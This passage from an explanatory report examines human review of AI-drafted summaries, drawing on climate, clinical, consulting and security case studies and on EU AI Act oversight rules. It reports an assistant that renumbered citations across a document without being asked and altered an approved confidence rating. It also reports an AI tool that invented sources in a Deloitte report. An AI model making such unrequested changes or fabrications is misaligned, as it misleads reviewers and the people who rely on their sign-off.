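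According to slides published by the National Academies, Cochrane's study compares human-only, semi-automated and fully automated methods in the same reviews. It could therefore show what the human check adds, which the study by Gartlehner and colleagues could not. Cochrane expects results in late 2026.

### From defined items to conclusions

Technical summaries contain many of the same kinds of items as extraction forms, such as doses, dates and test results. The extraction studies are good evidence that a model and a human checker can handle these items about as well as people alone, and faster. The evidence is strongest for published trials, which report their methods in fairly standard ways. *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline* notes that the benefit for other kinds of study is unclear. Hospital notes and system logs are even less uniform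 than those studies.

An extraction form also shows each missing fact as an empty box, which a free-text draft does not. Omissions were the most common error even with a form, so they are probably a bigger problem without one.

Assessing risk of bias takes more judgement than copying a number but less than writing a conclusion, because reviewers follow a fixed set of questions. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, otto-SR scored 0.98 and 0.95 with two such sets of questions, but 0.74 with a third, which reviewers use for studies of diagnostic tests. Nested Knowledge reports that RAISE still treats AI as a supplement to human appraisal for this task, because of a high risk of invented content.

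Drawing conclusions requires a further step, synthesis. Thomas and Hair write in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* that "Summarisation is not synthesis". According to Nested Knowledge, synthesis includes asking whether the studies can validly be combined and testing how robust the result is. Suppose three trials of a painkiller report relief of 10, 12 and 30 points, but the last measured pain after two days and the others after six months. A model could extract all three numbers correctly and still write a misleading sentence about the average.

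Researchers have measured this step much less. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* (2026), a blinded two-year research programme, assessed 51,352 extracted data points but only nine short texts describing a table's contents. Those texts also stay closer to the data than a recommendation about what to do next would.

Once an organisation has tested the model's accuracy on past cases, it can most safely apply the extraction results to the part of a summary that fits a preset list of items.

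## Case studies and records of working use

A climate project in late 2025 recorded in unusual detail the step from data to conclusions, which the systematic-review studies seldom measured. Like other records of working use, it followed experienced people working on a long, difficult document, but it had no comparison group.

### A climate report in three phases

*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) describes how 13 climate scientists wrote a report on the stability of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) with an assistant built on Google's Gemini models. The AMOC is a system of ocean currents that carries heat northward through the Atlantic, and there is conflicting evidence about how stable it is. The scientists wrote the report over five weeks in November and December 2025. Most of them had not published directly on the AMOC, but the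 group had long experience of leading reports for bodies such as the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel.

The assistant's screen combined a text editor, a list of source papers and a chat box. Scientists could edit by hand, or mark a passage and tell the assistant how to change it. The work went through three phases:

1. **Outline:** Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted an outline. The scientists revised it and chose which sections to work on.
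2. **Sections:** Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a newer model, expanded the revised outline into a full draft. It went through about 1,660 papers in batches, selected the most relevant ones and added citations. The scientists then edited the six sections in small groups.
3. **Final report:** The assistant joined the sections and merged their reference lists. Four scientists made a last pass, checked the content and signed it off, and the assistant ran an automatic check of the references.

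| Phase | Words in the assistant's version | Words after editing | Scientists | Versions | Logged time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | 798 | 2,107 | 8 | 16 | 5 h 17 min |
| Sections | 3,475 | 8,269 | 13 | 78 | 33 h 48 min |
| Final report | 7,787 | 7,918 | 4 | 10 | 7 h 28 min |
| Total | | | 13 | 104 | 46 h 33 min |

The model wrote no sections until the scientists had settled the outline, so the end of the first phase worked as a stage gate. Within each phase, the roles were much looser. Scientists could write a passage themselves or have the assistant do it, and about 80% of revisions came from the assistant. Because the project mixed fixed roles with joint revision, its results can't be credited to either one.

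Many of the assistant's revisions carried out detailed instructions. Gemini estimated that AI had contributed about 25% of the revised content, a figure that Buck and colleagues treat as exploratory. In one example, a scientist supplied the exact text for a passage on social and economic risks and asked the assistant to fit it into the existing paragraphs. The assistant did this, but it also renumbered the citations throughout the document without being asked. A scientist who checked only the new passage would have missed any mistake in the renumbering.

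### Retention and intervention

Buck and colleagues compared the assistant's first full draft with the final report, sentence by sentence. Two sentences match if they express the same theme, even if the wording differs. The team then calculated two measures:

retention = draft sentences with a match in the final report ÷ all draft sentences = 123 ÷ 131 = 93.9%

intervention = final sentences with no match in the draft ÷ all final sentences = 168 ÷ 288 = 58.3%

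For the outline, retention was 98.8% and intervention 37.2%. Gemini matched the sentences, and a team member checked every pair and every unmatched sentence and found no mistakes. A simpler method, which compared sentences using a numerical similarity score, gave broadly similar results.

A sentence counts as retained if the scientists kept its theme, even if they reversed its claim. Retention therefore measures whether the draft covered the right topics, but it is a poor measure of the draft's accuracy.

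The reported intervention figure of 58.3% depends heavily on length, because the report grew from 131 sentences in the draft to 288 in the final version. If each draft sentence had matched exactly one final sentence, 157 of the 288 (54.5%) would still have been new, so most of the figure could come from the added length alone. A person also did not necessarily write each new sentence. Buck and colleagues credit all of them to the scientists, although the assistant produced most revisions and sometimes added ideas of its own.

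### Two corrections that needed judgement

The draft claimed that scientists had reached a consensus that the AMOC is weakening and that human influence is a significant cause. There is no such consensus, and the final report says only that several lines of evidence suggest the circulation may have weakened since the mid-20th century. The error began in the model's first outline, which already listed a consensus on weakening. A reviewer had to know the field to catch it. Checking the sentence against the paper it cited might not have been enough, because a single paper can't establish what a whole field believes.

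The second correction concerned a confidence rating. Climate assessments attach phrases such as "medium confidence" to their findings to show how strong the evidence is and how well it agrees. The draft gave medium confidence to the claim that the AMOC had weakened since the pre-industrial era. In the final version, the scientists accepted that direct observations confirm a weakening early in this century, but gave low confidence to the claim that human activity alone caused a long-term decline.

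Buck and colleagues describe this as lowering the confidence in human attribution from medium to low. The printed change is slightly different, because the medium rating in the draft applied to the weakening itself, while the low rating in the final version applies to its cause. The scientists separated two questions that the draft had combined and judged the evidence on the harder one, the cause, to be weak. A policymaker who read only the draft might have thought the cause was better established than it was.

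The scientists' outline may have contributed to the problem. It gave medium confidence to a weakening since the mid-20th century, but the model's draft gave the same rating to a weakening over a much longer period. If the model took the rating from the outline, it changed an approved judgement when it wrote the draft. Scientists therefore still need to check how the model has used an outline they approved.

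Both corrections support the objection that analysis and judgement are hard to separate, because what looked like a routine summary already contained the model's judgements about the evidence. Both corrected sentences also appear to count as retained, since Buck and colleagues print the old and new versions as matched pairs. If so, the 93.9% includes the two sentences that most needed changing.

Other edits added evidence the draft had left out, including measurements of heat passing between air and sea and of the ocean's properties, which suggest that the circulation has been more stable than scientists once thought. Buck and colleagues thought the assistant had smoothed over such conflicts in the evidence to present a unified account. It also had trouble combining ranges from several studies and sometimes used a single number from one of them instead. When a scientist pressed it to consider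 a study with conflicting results, it could give that study too much space.

### How much time the assistant saved

The 46.5 logged hours come to about three and a half hours per scientist. In a survey afterwards, most of the participants who estimated the time for a comparable report without AI said 100 to 200 person-hours, which would mean the assistant made the work two to four times as fast. But four of the 13 thought it had made them more than ten times as fast. These conflicting figures are guesses, because nobody measured the time without AI.

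The logged hours are approximate because the software could count some idle time as work and didn't record proofreading done elsewhere. They also exclude the time spent collecting the 1,660 papers before the scientists started.

No second group wrote the same report without the assistant, or with the assistant but without the three phases, so the project can't show whether the assistant or the phases made the report more dependable. No one independently counted the errors in the final version either. The participants judged it themselves, and eight were satisfied, three neutral and two dissatisfied. None chose the top rating, which described the report as ready for peer review.

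The 13 scientists co-authored the paper with the Google DeepMind researchers who developed the tool. Both groups had reasons to hope it would work. But they published the drafts and final versions in full, so outsiders can check corrections like the two above.

The survey answers were mixed. No participant completely trusted the assistant to represent uncertainty and conflicting evidence, and four did not trust it at all. Ten had to rewrite one of its sections completely at least occasionally, and four agreed that its draft had narrowed the evidence or perspectives they considered. For future work of this kind, participants tended to favour more distinct roles, with a small core team drafting the text and others reviewing it. They had not tried that arrangement, so their preference is not evidence that it produces a better report.

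### How much clinicians would edit

A physician answering a patient may have minutes to improve a draft, whereas the climate scientists had weeks. Dartmouth's July 2026 news release *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians on a hospital system's messaging portal. The researchers warn that physicians may spend more time editing AI drafts than they would writing their own replies.

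The underlying study measured editing on far fewer messages. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, used 144,000 of the conversations as training data for models. They took their tests from the remaining 2,000 or so, in sets of 300, 100 and 300 messages. The scores also don't come from watching clinicians edit. A judge model compared each AI draft with a reply that a clinician had written separately, as follows:

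1. It took each sentence of the clinician's reply and looked for the same content in the draft.
2. If it found none, it counted the sentence as something the clinician would have to add.
3. It counted whatever remained unmatched in the draft as something the clinician would have to delete.

Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician would keep, and recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. The team combined them into one score:

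score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A draft scores 1 if its content exactly matches the clinician's. In the first test, paid clinicians answered 300 real messages without the time pressure of ordinary practice. Three small models, used without adaptation, averaged 0.26 on recall, meaning that their drafts contained about a quarter of what the clinicians wrote. They averaged 0.07 on precision, meaning that 93% of the draft text was not in the clinicians' replies. The combined score averaged 0.10.

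The drafts scored much higher, at 0.58, when the team compared only their themes, such as empathy, medical planning or questions about medication. They often covered the right kind of topic but said something different about it.

The models were particularly weak at asking patients for more information. Dartmouth gives the example of a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug who wrote about constant nausea. The AI suggested that the medication might require some changes to her diet. The physician asked whether she could be pregnant, which was the most important question and one that a draft can omit even when it agrees with the record.

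Dartmouth reports that adapting the models improved accuracy by 33% and reduced editing by 26%, but these gains start from a low base. With the team's own training method, the combined score for the small models rose from 0.10 to 0.14 on the 300 real messages and from 0.16 to 0.20 on the 100 partly artificial ones. Larger current models might do better, but the scores are also low partly because of the scoring method. Two good clinicians can answer the same message differently, and a clinician may be happy to send a draft she would have worded another way.

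Physicians who edit real drafts keep much of the text. In Seoul, five of six kept most of the model's wording, and residents in New York changed less than a third of the text. So the Dartmouth scores probably overstate how much clinicians will edit. They may better indicate how much of a clinician's own thinking is missing from a draft. If a physician accepts the advice about diet and never thinks of pregnancy, a record of her edits would make the review look quick and successful.

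Tim Burdick, a family physician who worked on the study, guesses that drafts will help substantially only when physicians have to edit less than 30% of the content. If they must change 75%, he thinks writing from scratch may be faster. The team has not yet measured how long physicians spend editing.

### Who corrected the dictated notes

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviews software that turns consultations into clinical records. It reports a much more encouraging result, that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figure appears in a passage about clinicians who edit and approve AI-generated notes, so a reader could easily conclude that clinicians had corrected drafts from a language model.

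The original study, *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), is older and involved another kind of reviewer. It examined 217 notes that physicians dictated in 2016 at two American health care organisations. Speech recognition software turned each recording into text. A professional transcriptionist edited the text to correct its wording, then the physician reviewed and signed it. The percentages are the share of notes with at least one error that could plausibly affect a patient's care or have other consequences, such as a billing mistake.

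| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 138 (63.6%) | 468 | 8,161 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 | 461 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 | 328 |

Review reduced the number of clinically significant errors by 447, and 427 of that reduction, or about 96%, came at the transcriptionist's stage. Physicians then reduced the remaining 41 errors by 20, or about half. They saw only errors that a trained specialist had already missed, so their lower rate doesn't make them worse reviewers than the transcriptionists. Physicians also changed the content of the notes, adding information to 59 and deleting some from 37.

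Some physicians, however, seem to have signed without reading carefully. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a conspicuous blank for the physician to fill in. Sixteen signed notes still contained such blanks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant.

This audit is some of the better evidence for dividing the work. One person checked the words, and the physician remained responsible for the content. Many newer systems leave both jobs to the physician. Zhou and colleagues warned that documentation errors might increase if clinicians took over all the editing without time to do it properly.

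The numbers themselves don't apply to language models. Speech recognition software is meant to reproduce what someone said and doesn't choose which facts to include. Many of its mistakes are also odder than a language model's, such as "grown mass" where the physician said "groin mass", although this one remained in a signed note.

The counts may also be too low. To find the errors, the team needed a correct version of every note. Students produced these versions by listening to the recordings with the transcriptionist's version as a guide, so they could have repeated a transcriptionist's mistake without noticing it. When two people checked the same 33 texts, each missed about 22% of the errors that the other found.

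### One practitioner's 200 interactions

Calboreanu (2026), in *Context Engineering*, offers a more recent record of work with explicit roles. It covers 200 interactions with four AI tools, including Claude and ChatGPT, over four months. The method has four stages:

1. The reviewer stage collects the requirements and identifies gaps and conflicts.
2. The design stage turns them into a plan.
3. The builder stage writes the document according to the plan.
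4. The auditor stage checks the document against the plan and the evidence, and sends problems back to the stage that caused them.

The operator accepted 110 of the 200 results (55%) at the first attempt, compared with 16 of 50 (32%) in a baseline without this structure. The average number of rounds per task fell from 3.8 to 2.0. The 23-point difference in first-time acceptance has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 38 points, assuming the interactions are independent, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

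Bias is a more likely explanation. A single person supplied all the data, and Calboreanu acknowledges that there was no controlled comparison. The tasks may have differed, and the operator may have become more skilled or less demanding. Accepting a document also doesn't make it correct, since a reviewer who overlooks an invented reference will record a success at the first attempt.

Even if the improvement is real, the roles may not have caused it. Calboreanu's explanation is that people often give a model incomplete information. Someone who only asks for a project status report gets a generic template, while someone who also supplies the project plan, last month's report and the intended reader gets a better draft. The structured method added information and roles together, so the same gain might have come from the information alone. The record is therefore weak evidence that explicit roles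 help, though it could give an organisation a reason to run a proper trial.

### A review that missed invented sources

The most useful record of a failure comes from an Australian government contract. In December 2024, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to examine the system that enforces job seekers' obligations. Deloitte issued its final report on 4 July 2025. Seven weeks later, a journalist asked about several sources cited in it that appeared not to exist.

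Deloitte explained what had happened in a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released. The client had agreed to AI tools for analysing computer code. Near the end of the project, however, Deloitte's team also used generative AI for two publishing tasks: shortening an existing summary of a court case, and completing and formatting the citations. The firm's in-house tool ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, both already old models by then.

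Both tasks introduced errors, although they look routine and safe. A model asked to complete a citation, not just format the details supplied, may need new details and can invent them. The court text being shortened was itself a summary, so staff who compared the short version only with that text would not have been checking it against the court's own documents.

Deloitte had trained its staff to check all AI output against the source material. According to its letter, staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. The client also looked at the references before publication. Emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released show that an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems three days before the final report, nine about broken links and three about page numbers. Testing links can't expose an invented book, because book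 citations usually have no link.

In the same emails, the journalist later asked about the court case. The report quoted a judge on the burden of proof, citing paragraphs 25 and 26 of her orders. According to the journalist, the orders contained neither the quotation nor those paragraphs. A reviewer could have found this by opening the document.

After publication, officials validated the references against the sources one by one and marked each as accurate or in need of review. They noted sources they couldn't find, a parliamentary report credited to the wrong committee and two authors whose first names were swapped.

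Better disclosure might have prompted a check of the references sooner, because an official who believes that people compiled them will look for typing mistakes and has little reason to ask whether each book exists. In correspondence that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released, a deputy secretary complained that Deloitte had never told the department that AI had caused the errors. She wrote that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use, and she asked it to repay the last instalment of A$97,587.11.

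The official accounts leave some doubt about how the review failed. In a September letter, Deloitte described a review that took place but missed errors. In its October letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both could be true if somebody read the text without checking it in the required way. The firm needs a better process if the existing one was poor, but if staff skipped part of a good process, it needs a stage gate that holds a report back until someone has opened every source.

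The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations warned that the errors in Deloitte's report could undermine the credibility of its analysis. Deloitte then issued a corrected version on 26 September, after a review under its chief risk officer, and maintained that the report's findings and recommendations had not changed. According to the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), another corrected version replaced it on 3 February 2026. A health workforce plan that Deloitte wrote for the government of Newfoundland and Labrador also contained invented citations, according to Canadian Accountant (2026).

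### What records can show about cause

A record of successive versions can be good evidence of what a particular step did. In the dictated notes, the transcriptionist's editing was the only step between the first text and the second, so even without a control group, it almost certainly caused the large fall in errors. Showing that dictation with review produces more accurate notes than typing would require a control group. An earlier study by Zhou and colleagues found 0.45 errors per 100 words in typed notes, compared with 0.3 in the signed notes here, but different physicians and patients could explain so small a gap.

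It is harder to tell why reports improved when an organisation changes its whole way of working. An organisation that introduces fixed roles may also buy a newer model, train its staff and tell them that managers are watching the results. Any of these could improve the reports. O'Kane and colleagues found that most of the evidence on software that drafts notes from consultations compares work before and after the software was introduced, without a control group. Claims about role division have the same problem.

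Usage logs, such as Meta's records of its A/B-testing agent, can show what people ask a model to do but not whether the resulting reports are right. Readers also can't tell from a log whether a reviewer who approved a draft checked it carefully or never read it, unless the log records which sources the reviewer opened.

Published cases are also unrepresentative, because developers have reasons to write about projects that went well, and failures become known when an outsider notices them. The Australian case shows that invented sources can get past a consulting firm and its client. It doesn't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many similar reports contain undiscovered errors.

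An organisation can make its records more informative with little effort by saving every draft before review. A specialist can later check a random sample of drafts and the matching final reports for errors. Comparing the two would show which errors review removed and which it added. The organisation could also introduce fixed roles first in randomly chosen teams and compare their reports with those of the other teams.

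## Interviews on roles and responsibility

Before an organisation can test fixed roles, it has to get its staff to agree on them. Three interview studies from 2026 describe how people decide who does what, and whom they expect to answer for mistakes. The participants designed software, defended computer networks or analysed business data, so these studies also cover work outside medicine.

### Tool or teammate

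In *To LLM, or Not to LLM*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais (2026) interviewed 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies. Participants described times when their teams had considered, used, limited or set aside a language model. The researchers built their categories from these accounts instead of starting with a theory, then refined the categories by interviewing 15 of the participants again.

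The interviewers did not bring up the distinction between a tool and a teammate, but it kept recurring in participants' accounts. A tool offers suggestions or drafts, and a person decides. A teammate contributes to the reasoning itself, which makes it harder to tell whose judgement the result reflects. Participants' concerns fell under five headings:

| | Model as a tool | Model as a teammate |
|---|---|---|
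| Who decides | A person | Shared or unclear |
| Who is accountable | A person who can justify the result | Disputed or hard to pin down |
| How people oversee the model | Explicit reviews, checkpoints and limits | Hard to define or enforce |
| How people explain errors | The tool has limits, or someone misused it | Nobody is sure who is responsible |
| Whether the organisation accepts it | Often, under existing rules | Often with disputes or delays |

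The issues under these headings came up whenever teams argued about a proposed use, but teams did not use them as a scoring sheet. Suppose an engineer has to report why a pump failed. If the engineer identifies the cause and the model writes it up, the engineer can defend the conclusion. If the model proposes the cause and the engineer finds it plausible, the model has made part of the decision, even though the engineer still signs the report.

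Some teams gave the model a narrower task, added reviews or rearranged the work so that people were visibly in control. When a team could not make the model's role clear, it often dropped the model despite expecting it to improve performance. One AI engineer said their team's breakthrough came from clarifying the model's role rather than improving the model.

Vishwarupe and colleagues don't say how many teams dropped a model, and they didn't test whether the expected gains were real. Teams that dropped one may have avoided unreliable reports or given up good ones. A clear role also doesn't guarantee a careful check, since the named reviewer may never open the sources.

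Participants welcomed the model as a teammate for brainstorming and early design, as long as a person made the final judgement. This is consistent with the argument for joint revision.

### Which reports security staff hand over

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 people from security operations centres at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The participants were analysts, engineers, managers and specialists who test defences by attacking them, and all had used language models. They listed possible uses for the models on an online whiteboard and ranked them by impact and feasibility. They also drew an ideal workflow and then argued against it.

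Participants were most willing to hand over writing. They found incident reports tedious to write, and one engineer said the reports varied in quality because analysts disliked writing them. Another engineer's centre was testing a model for writing report text but was unsure whether the quality would satisfy customers. The engineer later told the researchers that the centre was now using the model in its regular work. Thurner and colleagues don't report how the centre had settled its doubts.

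Almost all participants found models helpful for summarising threat intelligence, the daily flow of information about attackers and their methods. Some also used them to draft summaries for executives, though most thought this less valuable than other uses.

Most participants did not want a model to make core security decisions, such as whether an alert was a real attack. One manager said a model kept flagging the organisation's nightly backups as possible data theft, because both involve large encrypted transfers at night. The model had no information about the backup schedule.

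This example also raises doubts about having a model write the report. A model given the same logs but not the schedule could fluently describe a backup as an attack. An automated checker that reads only the finished report would also lack the schedule. The analyst therefore has to establish what happened before the model writes, or check the model's account against something other than the logs.

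About half the participants blamed missing context more than the model for such failures. They may be right, but Thurner and colleagues caution that security experts may not be experts on language models and could misjudge the cause.

### Disagreement over automated action

An analyst can correct a draft report before anyone acts on it, but an automated response, such as locking an account, takes effect immediately. One analyst considered such responses too risky. Another thought delay was more dangerous, because an administrator could unlock a wrongly locked account the next day.

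The chief information security officers argued that the number of alerts made automation essential. One worked at a company with more than 150,000 employees that already used a model for part of its response, such as sorting alerts about accounts that had logged in from two distant places within an impossibly short time.

Much of this disagreement may come from people having different mistakes in mind. A locked account may keep someone from working for a day, but a manager worried about a model isolating a critical server or blocking a legitimate business partner. An organisation could automate the actions that are easy to reverse and require human approval for the rest.

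Thurner and colleagues observed that managers emphasised automation while analysts emphasised manual checks. The analyst who feared delay doesn't fit that pattern, and the researchers did not design the study to compare roles.

Most participants preferred a model that raised too many alarms, which people would then check, to one that missed attacks. But analysts already receive so many false alarms that they risk overlooking real threats.

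### Why data workers rewrite summaries

Gu, Palani and Setlur (2026), in *I Need to Find That One Chart*, watched people write reports, whereas participants in the security study mostly discussed reports in general. They recruited ten data workers, with an average of 11 years' experience, from one analytics software company. Each used ChatGPT to analyse a survey of coffee drinkers and, more than a week later, summarised their findings for a non-technical investor and for an analyst who might continue the work. A prototype built on GPT-4o helped them find earlier results and could rewrite their text to a chosen length, technical level and formality.

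Seven participants added details about how they had done the analysis. One told the analyst that the original cleaning had replaced missing values with averages. The participant had asked ChatGPT to remove those averages and suggested double-checking the file. Without that note, the analyst might have mistaken averages for survey answers.

Seven participants also wrote their own notes about context, such as the questions the business wanted to answer. One called this "human color" and doubted it would come from a conversation with the model. Such facts were often missing from the conversation, so they count as added context rather than repaired omissions.

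Participants also changed the order, format and length of the summaries. One found a regenerated summary too short to make an investor feel comfortable. All but one participant wanted to stay involved in the writing, and the other preferred to send the original conversation.

Several interviewees wanted a draft they could work through and mark up, not a finished text. One wanted the model to organise everything first and the interface to provide bookmarks, because it was easy to lose track in a long conversation. Another wanted to pin useful results during the analysis instead of organising them afterwards. The conversations averaged almost 30 exchanges, and after a week everyone had to refresh their memory of their own work. Someone who signs a report months later would probably need bookmarks and pinned results even more.

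Four participants stressed control over the text when the stakes were high. One said that for an important presentation, it mattered more to be able to "stand behind what I've done". A participant in Vishwarupe and colleagues' study used almost the same words about being accountable for a decision.

Gu and colleagues explain why people rewrite a model's text. They did not check the summaries for errors or give them to the intended readers, so the study can't show whether the changes made the summaries more accurate or useful.

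### Who answers for a signed report

One chief information security officer in the security study asked who would be responsible for a model's mistake: the analyst, the manager, the security officer or the vendor. The officer added that customers locked out of their data by attackers would not care about the technology and would want accountability.

Organisations have often decided who is responsible before the work starts. Under the RAISE guidance, authors are responsible for the whole systematic review, including any work done by AI. When the Australian department found invented sources in its report, it asked for money back from Deloitte rather than from the company that made the model.

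Readers can tell from a signature whom to ask about an error, but not whether the signer had a fair chance of finding it. The signature looks the same whether an engineer had an afternoon and the full test data or ten minutes and only the draft. An organisation could make signatures more informative by having people sign for specific checks. For example, one person could confirm that every figure matches the test data, and another could take responsibility for the conclusion.

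Even a clearly assigned check can lapse. A manager in the security study described how people come to trust a model that works well, skip one review because it is easier, and then keep skipping them, until the model is making more of the decisions without anyone noticing. A few participants admitted that they did not always verify the model's output.

Participants attributed over-reliance to time pressure, fatigue, lack of expertise and the model's convincing explanations. They also thought that analysts feel less personally accountable when they share a decision with an AI. If so, vague roles might make people check less carefully and make it harder to assign responsibility afterwards. These are participants' opinions, and the study did not measure how any of these factors affected checking.

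### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). This oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.14*, a summary by a compliance company, the arrangements must enable the people in charge of oversight to:

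- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it;
- intervene and stop the system.

Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* notes that Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A junior employee who can correct a draft's spelling but cannot withhold the draft would not have enough authority.

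For systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, the legal text in *Article 14* also requires two qualified people to verify an identification separately before anyone acts on it. Some uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt. The rule resembles double data extraction in a systematic review.

Many technical summaries probably fall outside Article 14, because writing summaries does not by itself make a system high-risk. The high-risk categories are the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as certain uses in recruitment and law enforcement, and AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. A tool that summarises job applications for a recruiter might count as high-risk, but one that summarises server logs for an engineer probably would not.

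Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Commission's *Article 14* page shows the text as amended in July 2026 by the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed its application. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I.

The AI Act is unusual among laws in mentioning automation bias by name. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that the Act divides responsibility for reducing the bias unevenly between providers and the organisations that use their systems. Providers must enable people to be aware of the bias. Security staff named time pressure and fatigue among the causes of over-reliance, but a provider can't give a reviewer more time or a lighter workload.

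Awareness of automation bias may also achieve little by itself. In the DeepMind experiment, raters followed wrong verdicts despite several on-screen warnings. An organisation could therefore tell its reviewers about the bias, as the law intends, and still send out reports with errors they should have caught. Article 14 doesn't settle who must pay for the harm from such an error.

### What interviews leave unmeasured

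Interviews are good evidence of how people negotiate roles. An error count would not have shown why a team rejected a model it expected to perform well, or why a data worker rewrote a correct paragraph. But interviews are much weaker evidence of how carefully people check reports. Thurner and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have exaggerated how thoroughly they validated a model's output.

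*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 74 studies on using AI to investigate cyber threats and analyse publicly available information. It found none that measured whether AI-assisted reports made decisions faster, more accurate or better calibrated, meaning that people's confidence matched how often they were right. Fourteen studies dealt mainly with collecting information and 12 with analysing it, but only four with supporting decisions and four with human review.

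The team analysed only 48 of the survey's 74 studies in full detail and used most of the others, including some on surgery and quantum computing, only as background. They chose the studies by hand, so they could have missed one that measured decisions.

Palmieri and colleagues recommend that models collect and sort information while analysts verify it, write the reports and support decisions. This division of roles still needs testing, as does the climate scientists' preference for more distinct roles. Clearer roles may make a team's reports more accurate, or they may only make it clear whom to ask about errors. To find out, someone would have to check the reports against their sources.
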